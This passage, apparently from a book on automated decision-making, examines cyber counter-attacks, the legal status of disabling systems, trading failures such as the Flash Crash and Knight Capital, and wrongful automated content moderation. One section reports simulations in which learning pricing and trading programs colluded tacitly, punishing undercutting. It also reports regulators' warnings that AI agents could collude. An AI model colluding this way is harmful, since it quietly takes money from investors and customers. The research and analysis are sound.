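All of this assumes that defenders act on their own network. A hospital knows roughly what its computers do, keeps copies of its data and can send someone to reconnect a machine. It has none of these advantages on a stranger's computer, and the owner hasn't agreed to the risk. American and British law generally forbids companies from altering someone else's computer without permission, even to stop an attack coming from it.

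Courts can authorise exceptions. In 2021 a judge allowed the FBI to remove malicious software from hundreds of American computers whose owners hadn't removed it. But court approval doesn't prevent mistakes. In 2014 Microsoft obtained an order to take control of web addresses belonging to No-IP, an internet company, because criminals were using some of them. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but a technical error also cut off legitimate customers, millions of them according to No-IP.

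Acting on other people's machines is especially dangerous because the defender may misidentify the attacker. Attackers often route their traffic through computers they don't own. Suppose a bank's defence program traces an attack to a server at a dental clinic. If the program blocks traffic from the clinic, the dentists can't use online banking until the bank lifts the block. If it disables the server, the clinic loses its appointments and X-rays, which the bank can't restore because it has no copies.

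The program in this example correctly identified the clinic's computer as the source of the traffic, but it was wrong about who was responsible. The argument that machines recognise things more reliably than they recognise people therefore does little to support automatic retaliation, which depends on a judgement about people. A person who investigated for a day might also get it wrong, but would have time to telephone the clinic.

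Between states, the same mistake could start a conflict. If the server belonged to a neutral country's power company, a program that struck back within seconds would damage that country's services before any official knew about the attack. According to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state is responsible for its mistake. The manual isn't binding, but it was written by a large group of international lawyers brought together by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia.

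### Whether disabling a computer is an attack

In an armed conflict, the rules on distinction and proportionality protect civilians and civilian objects from "attacks". An attack in this sense can be defensive, so the word would cover a program that struck back at an enemy. But lawyers disagree about whether it covers an operation that stops a computer working without physically damaging it, and about whether data is an object at all:

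| | Is disabling a system an attack? | Is data an object? |
|---|---|---|
| Most authors of the Tallinn Manual | Yes, if repairing it requires new physical parts. Some would include reinstalling software | No, because it isn't visible and tangible |
| France | Yes, if the system stops providing its service, even temporarily | Civilian content, such as bank and medical data, is protected |
| Israel | No, unless physical damage or injury is expected | No |
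| ICRC | Yes, if the operation is designed to disable it | Essential civilian data should have the same protection as paper files |

Suppose an enemy deliberately caused a failure like CrowdStrike's during a war. This would clearly be an attack on the French view, but on the Israeli view only if the enemy expected it to cause physical harm. Most of the Tallinn experts would probably judge it by the repair needed. Technicians fixed the CrowdStrike failure by deleting a file, without having to replace any parts, so the stricter members of the group might say that nothing had been damaged.

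All of them agree that an operation is an attack if the attacker can reasonably expect it to kill or injure people. The ransomware study therefore matters legally as well as medically, because it makes it easier to foresee that patients will die if a hospital loses its computers. The law also gives hospitals special protection, whatever lawyers decide about data.

The French and Red Cross approach seems better suited to a society that depends on computers. If data isn't an object, an army that burns a paper archive of pension records has attacked a civilian object, but one that erases the same records from a server may not have, even though the pensioners go without their money in both cases. However, Israel's position is clearer. If every temporary loss of service were an attack, jamming a civilian radio station for an hour might count as one, yet armies have jammed broadcasts for decades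 without anyone regarding it as an attack. A reasonable compromise might protect the data and services that civilians need to live, much as Shue and Wippman proposed for power and water.

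## Automated trading

A trading program acts in a market that others also use, while a hospital's defence program acts mostly on the hospital's own computers. Few other civilian machines do as much as trading programs without anyone's approval. People accept this partly because the programs act only on prices and positions (the shares or contracts a trader holds). Their mistakes cost money, and exchanges can cancel some of the worst trades.

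### How a program decides to trade

Suppose the highest price anyone is offering for a share is $20.00, and the lowest price at which anyone will sell is $20.02. The two-cent gap is called the spread. A market-making program tries to earn it by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one, over and over:

1. It receives every new order and price from the exchange.
2. It estimates what the share is worth, perhaps from the price of a related contract.
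3. It chooses a price and a quantity, taking account of how many shares it already holds.
4. A separate check blocks the order if it exceeds the firm's limits.
5. The exchange matches the order with somebody else's, and the program updates its records and starts again.

After a person has decided to buy or sell a large amount, an execution program splits the order into small pieces so that it doesn't move the price too much.

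People design the strategy, set the limits and switch the program on, but they can't approve each trade. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied more than 15,000 accounts that traded a popular American futures contract in May 2010. Together, the 16 fastest accounts took part in about six trades a second, and they made up a third of the volume on ordinary days.

This speed has benefits. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) found that more algorithmic trading narrowed the spreads on large companies' shares, though it had no clear effect on small companies' shares. If a spread narrows by one cent, a pension fund that buys a million shares and later sells them saves about $10,000. The study used a change in 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange began updating its published prices automatically, which made algorithmic trading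 easier. The exchange switched different stocks over at different times, so comparing them separated the effect of algorithms from other changes in the market. But share prices were rising fairly calmly in 2003, so the study doesn't show how algorithms behave in a panic.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. Their report, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote, begins with a group of mutual funds protecting itself against a fall in the shares it owned. At 2:32 p.m. the group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

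The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next; if 80,000 did, it would try to sell 7,200. This makes sense if high volume means there are plenty of buyers, but fast traders were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

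Meanwhile the real buyers were disappearing. According to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the investigation, there were standing offers to buy about 100,000 contracts that morning. By 2:40 p.m. there were offers for 15,000, and five minutes later for only about 1,000. The regulators concluded that high volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity" (reprinted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010).

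The price of the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes when, at 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped trading in it for five seconds. The price then steadied and rose 6.4% in the next 23 minutes.

Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. Trading firms told Berman's team they had pulled back because they had reached their own risk limits or suspected their data was wrong. When Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23%, buyers across the whole market were offering less than $25 million for them. The shares fell to 36% below their earlier price, then rose more than 25% in five minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points at its worst, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

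Many people blamed the fast traders for the crash. In an earlier version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not caused it but had made it worse. In the published version, they reported that how the fast traders traded didn't change significantly as prices fell. These findings are compatible, because the fast traders' normal behaviour can be harmful in an abnormal market. On ordinary days they made 34% of the purchases that accepted a seller's asking price, but 58% of those made just before the asking price rose. They were buying the last contracts at the old price before slower traders could react, and they sold in the same way before a fall. This speeds up small price movements in both directions when the market is calm, and it speeds up the fall when nearly everyone is selling.

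The fast traders couldn't have absorbed the big sale, because together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The crash could happen without any program malfunctioning. The fund's program followed its instructions, and the firms that stopped trading were being prudent. Testing each program by itself might well have found nothing wrong.

A human trader, Navinder Sarao, may also have contributed to the crash. He had used software to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud. How much his orders affected the crash is disputed, but his case shows that people can deceive a program that acts on prices by feeding it false ones, much as an army can deceive a weapon's sensor.

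The clearest losers were people who sold at the bottom, including small investors with stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell automatically if a price falls too far. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades but let other badly priced trades stand. An investor who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who sold it for $18 did not. Cancellation could also hurt a buyer who had already resold the cheap share and had to buy a replacement at full price.

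### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 one American firm lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, and one of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened:

1. Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the part that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test whether the feature still worked.
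2. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused the signal for switching on Power Peg. A technician installed it on seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked.
3. From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, a system sent 97 emails to staff that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
4. The market opened at 9:30. The eighth server received the signal, started Power Peg and kept sending orders without noticing that they had already been filled.
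5. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. This activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. It bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares, most of which it didn't own.

People were supervising the system. Senior staff saw the unwanted shares building up soon after the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't display account limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that held the shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. A program that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones could have caught the error without identifying its cause. Human supervision was a poor substitute for a better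 machine, as it was with the Patriot missile crews.

Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and outside investors put in $400 million in return for most of the company. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the first case under the SEC's market access rule (SEC, 2013). Some other traders got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight was responsible for over half the trading.

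Supporters of letting AI act autonomously on things would want a failure to turn out roughly like Knight's. Knight paid for most of its own mistake, a regulator established who was responsible, and nobody died. The outcome might have been different if Knight had been a bank that held people's wages.

### Limits instead of approvals

Regulators have responded to these failures by limiting programs' total activity and how far prices can move, rather than by requiring a person to approve each trade.

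| Safeguard | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits (SEC Rule 15c3-5) | Block orders that look wrong or exceed a firm's credit or capital limits | The firm has connected the limits to every program that sends orders |
| Kill function (EU rules) | Lets a firm immediately cancel all its orders that haven't yet traded | Somebody notices in time |
| Price bands (US) | Prevent trades too far from a share's recent average price, and pause trading if it stays at the edge | The recent average is a sensible guide |
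| Market-wide halts (US) | Stop all share trading if the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | Buyers will return once they have had time to think |

Rule 15c3-5, which was already in force when Knight failed, also requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply, so a named person has to answer for them. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that, through a drafting error, said only that the firm had "processes" to comply. A kill function would have helped Knight if someone had used it in the first minute, but it couldn't have undone completed trades.

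Pre-trade limits also might not have prevented the Flash Crash. The fund's order was neither a mistake nor, as far as we know, more than it could afford. Price bands and trading halts are designed for such cases. Berman explained that it helps if they apply to everyone, because during the crash each firm had its own rules for when to stop trading. The firms stopped at different times, so orders kept arriving after many buyers had left. About five weeks later, exchanges began pausing trading in any S&P 500 stock that moved 10% or more within five minutes. Price bands later replaced this system.

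The five-second pause in 2010 is good evidence that a halt can help, though it is only one case and we can't know what would have happened without it. Halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times. Many of the pauses affected funds that hold a basket of shares, and traders struggled to value a fund when some of the shares it held weren't trading.

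Limits of this kind suit trading unusually well because a program can add up its orders in dollars and stop at a fixed total. An autonomous weapon has no similarly simple way to measure how close a city is to losing its water. But a firm's capital limit measures only the danger to the firm, and leaves out the effect of the same trades on other people's pensions.

### From market prices to household budgets

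A pension fund that held its shares throughout the Flash Crash lost very little from it, since most prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m. Kirilenko and colleagues thought such events probably have little effect on how well markets allocate money. A fall does lasting damage mainly when an investor has to sell before prices recover.

Investors who have borrowed money are often in this position. In September 2022, British government bonds fell sharply, and funds that managed pension schemes' investments had to sell bonds to raise cash. Their sales pushed prices down further until the Bank of England stepped in and bought £19 billion of bonds. These funds have since had to keep larger reserves, and they coped with another fall in March 2026, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026).

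In that second episode, hedge funds cut their borrowing against British government bonds by £19 billion, or 21%, and their selling amplified the rise in interest rates. The interest rate on two-year government borrowing rose by a full percentage point. Lenders use such rates to price mortgages, and an extra percentage point on a £200,000 loan costs about £2,000 a year. But the rise was mainly due to war in the Middle East and its effect on energy prices. Nobody has worked out how much the hedge funds contributed, or how much of that was due to their software.

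There is therefore strong evidence that forced selling moves prices, but little evidence that automation makes households' loans more expensive, and even less that it raises food and fuel prices. Economists disagree about whether financial investors helped to raise food prices in 2007 and 2008, but they mostly argue about how much money investors put in, not how fast their programs traded. Any effect on food prices matters because a family that spends half its income on food needs another 5% of its income to buy the same food after a 10% price rise. A loss like that can do serious harm, as in the earlier case of the fishing family whose boat is sunk.

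Cryptocurrency markets offer a clearer example of automatic forced sales. Someone with $1,000 can borrow $9,000 and buy $10,000 of bitcoin. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out their own money, so the exchange's software sells the bitcoin shortly before the price falls that far. The sale pushes the price down a little, which may trigger the same rule for the next customer. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of such positions within a day. This affected about 1.6 million traders, according to the data company CoinGlass. The $19 billion is the size of the positions, and the traders' own losses were smaller.

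Some exchanges also closed the profitable positions of other customers, because the losers' money didn't cover what the winners were owed. Binance, the largest exchange, later paid about $283 million in compensation, mostly to customers hurt by faulty prices on its platform. Crypto exchanges have no shared system for halting trading, so selling could continue without a break.

A program that closes a customer's position is hard to classify because it acts on both a thing and a person. It sells an asset in response to a price, but the sale also affects that customer's account and may empty it. The customer agreed to the rule in advance, which seems to matter more to its fairness than whether we call the target a position or a person.

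### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Trading programs can also do harm without any crash. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two firms selling similar products. Each firm used a learning program that tried different prices, recorded the profits and gradually favoured whatever had worked best. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. The researchers measured the result as

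$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_C}{\pi_M - \pi_C}$$

where π is the average profit per firm, π_C is the profit under ordinary competition, and π_M is the profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly. A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means a perfect cartel. The programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own in response, and both prices rose again over the next few rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels deter it. Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a very stable market, so real firms might not get the same result. Collusion also weakened as the number of firms grew.

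In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji found something similar in a simulated financial market. Their learning programs had private information about what an asset was worth. The programs learned to trade on it less aggressively than they would have if they had competed hard, which kept the price from soon reflecting the information and kept their profits high. Sometimes they held back because aggressive trading would provoke retaliation from the others. In other conditions, bold strategies had done badly early on by chance, and the programs stopped trying them. This second kind of restraint involves no threat and nothing like an agreement, so it would be especially hard to prohibit.

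There is some evidence from real markets, though it comes from petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German towns with two competing stations and found that profit margins rose after both appeared to adopt pricing software, but not after only one did. They had to infer which stations used the software from how their prices changed. The evidence for financial markets still comes mainly from simulations. In *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has nevertheless warned that AI trading agents could collude.

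Such collusion has no identifiable victim. Suppose it cost investors a tenth of a cent per share on ten billion shares a day. No single investor would notice, but investors together would lose $10 million a day, and after 46 trading days they would have lost as much as Knight did. Halts and price bands wouldn't help because they respond to sudden movements, and these prices would be steady and only slightly unfair. Competition law may not help much either, since it usually requires agreement or contact between firms.

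### AI agents in markets

Most of the programs described so far follow fairly narrow rules. Firms are now introducing AI agents, which can pursue a goal in ways that nobody specified in detail. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with another British regulator, covered how firms use these agents. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% let agents act within set restrictions, 22% gave them "conditional autonomy", and only 2% gave them broad autonomy. The survey covered the whole financial industry, so these figures don't show how much agents trade. Still, firms that have let simple programs trade freely for decades seem much more careful with agents, although both act on the same prices. This caution probably has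 more to do with how predictable the software is than with what it acts on.

Regulators worry most about many agents doing the same thing at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in 2025 that more advanced AI could lead firms to hold similar positions and react alike in a crisis, which would worsen shocks and could raise borrowing costs for ordinary businesses. In March 2026 the Bank judged that firms weren't yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system. In November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) pointed to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups.

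The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation by an international body that coordinates financial regulators, proposes 12 practices for firms, covering matters such as testing, oversight by senior managers and incident handling. Such practices might well have saved Knight, whose problems were nearly all internal. They would have helped less in the Flash Crash, in which sensible decisions by separate firms had a harmful combined effect.

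The Bank is running simulations to study that kind of interaction. They include tests of "herding" (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026) and an international project called Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in an artificial market. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, has said new rules may be necessary. Simulations can show that a particular group of agents tends to sell together, but real firms may use different models and change them often.

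The Bank is also concerned about agents that work for ordinary customers. An agent that moves someone's savings to a safer bank whenever it reads worrying news could be doing what its owner wants. But if a million agents read the same false rumour on the same evening, they could empty a healthy bank before its staff arrived in the morning.

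## Content moderation

Social networks let software remove millions of posts without anyone approving each removal. Removing a post stops its author from saying something, and platforms often hold the removal against the author later. The software therefore acts on people as well as things, although the term "content moderation" suggests only the latter.

### From a post to its author

Suppose a woman uploads a photograph. Platforms differ in the details, but their software can take roughly six steps:

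| Step | What the software does | What happens to the author |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Compares a digital fingerprint of the file with those of known illegal files | Nothing, unless it matches |
| Classify | Estimates how likely a new post is to break a rule | Nothing until the platform acts on the estimate |
| Reduce visibility | Shows the post to fewer people | She loses readers, perhaps without knowing |
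| Remove | Takes the post down | She loses the post and may get a strike |
| Suspend | Closes her account, temporarily or for good | She loses contacts, messages and perhaps income |
| Report | Sends the file and her details to the authorities | The police may investigate her |

Moderation actions up to and including removal are object-directed, while suspending or reporting a user is person-directed. Strikes connect the two. According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the body that reviews moderation at Meta, the company may add a strike to an author's record when it removes a post from Facebook or Instagram. Strikes expire after a year, but an account that collects enough of them loses some features and is eventually closed permanently. A few violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, can close an account after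 one post. A program that only judged posts could therefore still cause people to be banned, because its removals could add strikes to their records.

Files vary a good deal in how much they reveal about their authors. A known image of child abuse is illegal in nearly anyone's hands, much as a warship is a military target whoever commands it, and matching only has to recognise the file. A classifier has to judge new files. A new photograph of a naked child may be evidence of a crime or a picture for a doctor, and the two could look identical. The photograph's status depends on facts that it doesn't contain, as a truck's status may depend on whether an army has requisitioned it.

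### Accurate filters and wrong removals

Suppose a network gets a billion posts a day, and 0.1% of them break its rules. A filter catches 90% of those but also flags 0.1% of the allowed posts. The network removes everything the filter flags.

| | Posts a day | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Break the rules | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| Allowed | 999,000,000 | 999,000 |

The filter classifies 99.9% of posts correctly, but about 53% of its removals (999,000 out of 1,899,000) are wrong. As with the infected hospital computers, most alarms are false because real cases are rare.

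Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, and Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. The owner of the invented filter could also truthfully report wrongly removing less than 0.1% of all content.

Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a more useful measure. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that large platforms published under European rules for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 96%, far better than the 47% in the example. To match it, the invented filter could flag only about one allowed post in 27,000. Even so, Facebook reported taking 172 million actions in the EU on its own initiative to enforce its terms, and if 4% of those were wrong, nearly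 7 million would be mistakes.

YouTube reported 99% accuracy for users' content, although by its own figures its system caught only 0.15% of violations. A filter that removed nothing would be almost as accurate, because most posts break no rules. The platforms also measured their accuracy themselves.

Wrongful removals matter more if they lead to a ban. At the hypothetical filter's error rate, someone who publishes ten allowed posts a day would lose three or four of them a year. If mistakes were random and each one brought a strike, about 30% of such users would get at least five wrongful strikes in a year, but only about 0.4% would get at least ten. The threshold therefore matters, but the Oversight Board found that Meta had published two different ones for a 30-day restriction, five strikes on one page and ten on another. Real mistakes also aren't random. A photographer of artistic nudes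 may set off the same filter repeatedly, so a small group of people could receive most of the wrongful strikes.

### The fathers whom Google reported

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, known publicly only as Mark, photographed his toddler's genitals because a doctor needed to see an infection. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered. Two days after Mark took the pictures, Google disabled his account and later rejected his appeal, according to Gizmodo. Google also reported the pictures to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes such reports to the police. American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material once they know about it.

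Police obtained search warrants for Mark's data, and he learned of the investigation only ten months later. They concluded that "no crime occurred", according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. Mark had lost his emails, contacts, phone plan and pictures of his son's first years, and Google still refused to restore his account after he sent it the police finding. EFF, an American digital-rights group, says that police in Houston also cleared a second father whom Google had reported over pictures for a doctor.

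When the New York Times reported the cases in 2022, a Google spokesperson said that the company follows American law in defining child abuse material, according to PhoneArena's *Man cleared by cops after taking medical photo of his kid*. Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* says that using confirmed abuse images to find identical or similar ones gives the company "an incredibly low false positive rate". This may well be true of matching, but it doesn't explain what happened to Mark, whose pictures were new and so couldn't have been on any list of known files.

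Google suspended about 270,000 accounts over child sexual abuse material in one six-month period. If only one suspension in a thousand were wrong, about 270 people would have lost their accounts and come under suspicion of a serious crime.

Human review didn't prevent the mistake. EFF says Google's employees looked through Mark's whole family photo collection as well as the picture the software had flagged. The police reached the right conclusion, probably because they investigated what had happened and not only what the picture showed.

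These systems also protect children. Google's *What is CSAM?* describes a case in which a report about one known file led police to a man who was abusing children in his care, and to the rescue of three children. Stopping all automatic reporting because of Mark's case would allow some abuse to continue for longer. A more sensible policy would treat a match with a known file differently from a classifier's prediction, and would restore people's accounts once the police have cleared them.

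### Lost evidence of war crimes

Removing a post can do serious harm even if the post breaks the rules. Videos of Syrian government aircraft dropping barrel bombs on towns are graphic, but they are also evidence. The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* (2017) reported complaints from human rights groups that removals were putting cases against war criminals at risk. The Syrian archivist Hadi Al Khatib said YouTube had removed more than 200,000 videos of bombings, according to the Social Science Research Council.

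By June 2020, about 21% of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos that the Syrian Archive had catalogued were no longer available. YouTube may not have removed all of them, since people also delete their own videos or close their accounts.

Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* quotes YouTube describing its system as "cutting-edge machine-learning technology" for finding violent and other prohibited content. YouTube said in 2017 that it sometimes made the wrong decision because of the volume of videos, and that it restored videos it had removed by mistake.

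But platforms usually restore a video only if someone asks. The person who filmed a bombing may be dead or in hiding, and the survivors who need the evidence may never have had a YouTube account. Unlike Mark, they aren't notified when the platform removes a video. A researcher at Human Rights Watch told Press Gazette that some of this material has "crucial and irreplaceable value". A video is permanently lost if the platform deletes its copy and nobody else has kept one.

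Human Rights Watch (2020) accepts that platforms have good reasons to remove content that promotes violence, but wants an independent archive to preserve the material for investigators. An archive seems a better remedy than a more accurate filter because it would let a platform hide a video from the public without destroying evidence.

### Suspensions at Meta in 2025

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their accounts. More than 500 contacted the BBC, and many said that Meta had falsely accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes several cases. A Dutch shop owner lost an account with more than 5,000 followers, and lost some of her customers as a result. A British man with advanced lung cancer couldn't reach his online support groups for 12 days after Meta accused him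 of breaking its cybersecurity rules.

Meta banned a former teacher, whom the BBC called Ryan, for child exploitation, and he spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked his case and upheld the ban. Meta later restored his account and apologised, but banned him again within hours of the BBC asking about him. He was afraid the police would come to his door.

Meta acknowledged that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups but denied that there was a wider problem. It repeatedly declined to comment on the complaints, though it often restored accounts after the BBC raised them. In July 2025 it said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those removals were wrong. The number of complaints isn't a reliable measure of wrongful removals, because people whom Meta rightly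 banned also have reasons to complain.

The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible comments on account bans before its 2026 decision. Many people said Meta had banned them for child exploitation although they had never posted anything like it. The Board asked platforms to tell users what part automation played and to prioritize human review in borderline cases. Meta welcomed the decision and said it would review the recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

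### The case for automation

A moderator who spent ten seconds on each post could check about 2,500 in a seven-hour day. The invented network would need nearly 400,000 moderators to check its billion posts, but only about 750 to check the 1.9 million that its filter flags. A human check before each removal is therefore more practical than the total volume suggests, although ten seconds isn't long enough to understand a joke in an unfamiliar dialect.

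Checking material before removing it also takes time, and abusive material can spread quickly. In March 2019 a gunman broadcast live on Facebook as he attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of those before anyone could see them. If moderators had reviewed each copy before blocking it, many more people would have seen the killings.

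Delay also harmed the journalist in the Oversight Board's case. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted pictures of her with a bullseye over her face, and Meta acted only after she complained to employees she knew. The Board agreed with the permanent ban but criticised Meta for leaving her at risk for so long. Better software might have found the posts sooner.

Watching killings and child abuse all day can also make human moderators ill. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In a Kenyan lawsuit, a doctor diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, according to filings that became public in 2024. People who join a lawsuit may be worse affected than their colleagues, so these cases don't show how common the disorder is.

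The 750 moderators in the example would each see about 1,200 real violations a day. Letting software remove the clearest ones without a human check would spare them much of that exposure. More autonomy in moderation can therefore also protect the moderators, whereas in weapons it usually means less human protection for the people under attack.

This benefit has limits. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta trained its AI moderators partly on earlier human decisions, so people had already seen some of this material. People also have to check the software's mistakes, and those who handle only the hardest cases may have an even worse job. In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, Heer (2026) argues that human and AI moderation both have serious problems, and that Meta created this dilemma by letting its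 platforms grow so large. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't settle whether people or AI should review the content.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms automate their first decision to restrict a post or an account, but they must give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule or law the platform relied on, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the result (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026). Users can then complain to the platform, which must have qualified staff supervise the outcome and may not decide the complaint solely by automated means. These duties apply to both posts and accounts, and are separate from the limits that data-protection law sets on automated decisions.

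"Supervise" is a weak requirement. An employee who approved one of an AI system's answers every ten seconds might meet it, but wouldn't have helped Mark.

Platforms also send their statements to a public register, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In one six-month count, 367 platforms submitted 3.8 billion statements, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. Many of these statements concern unsafe products or missing consumer information, so the figures cover shopping sites as well as social networks.

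The 43% is also unreliable, and the true share could be much higher. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, while Facebook and Instagram marked none, despite reporting extensive automated moderation elsewhere. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, although it made them almost immediately.

In its first two years, the EU's Digital Services Act led platforms to reverse almost 50 million content moderation decisions, or 30% of the 165 million that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal if they think they have a good case. However, many people with good cases never appeal.

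Users can also go to an independent body. The best evidence on how this works comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026:

| What the user challenged | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Leaving a harmful post up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

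Users won least often in disputes about suspensions, but platforms may have supplied the content mainly in cases they expected to win. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could properly review fewer than 3% of them. In the cases the Centre decided about removed posts, platforms supplied the content about a third of the time. MyJoyOnline reported that Meta provided material in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account cases. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content, and sometimes they argued that bans for repeated violations fell outside this part of the law.

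When a platform sends nothing, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default, but its decisions aren't binding. It also doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material, so it couldn't help people like Ryan. Action against a person, which is more serious than removing a single post, is therefore harder to check independently. It would be easier to check if the distinction between things and people guided the system well.

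### More AI in 2026

In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside moderation companies and more on advanced AI. It said that in early tests the new systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. AI would take over repetitive work such as reviewing graphic content, while people would keep "a key role" in appeals against account bans and in reports to the police. This is close to a rule that AI may act on posts but not on people, except that Meta doesn't promise that a person will approve the original ban.

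By June, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests. The company aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). In July, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users who appealed a wrongful ban often encountered more AI.

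Some employees told journalists that the change was a "mess", that teams had lost up to half their staff, and that the software missed nuances, especially in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Both accounts could be true, because average performance can improve while Kenyan or Czech users get worse decisions. Meta would need to publish results for each language to show that this isn't happening.

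On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Its administrators couldn't get back in for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting and sharing. The next day it said its security systems had detected an AI tool rapidly reading profiles and posts, and had wrongly taken the account down. If so, the mistake was as much one of cyber defence as of moderation, because the software wasn't judging a post. Meta restored the account the same day, but the coalition couldn't recover the time it had lost during the protest.

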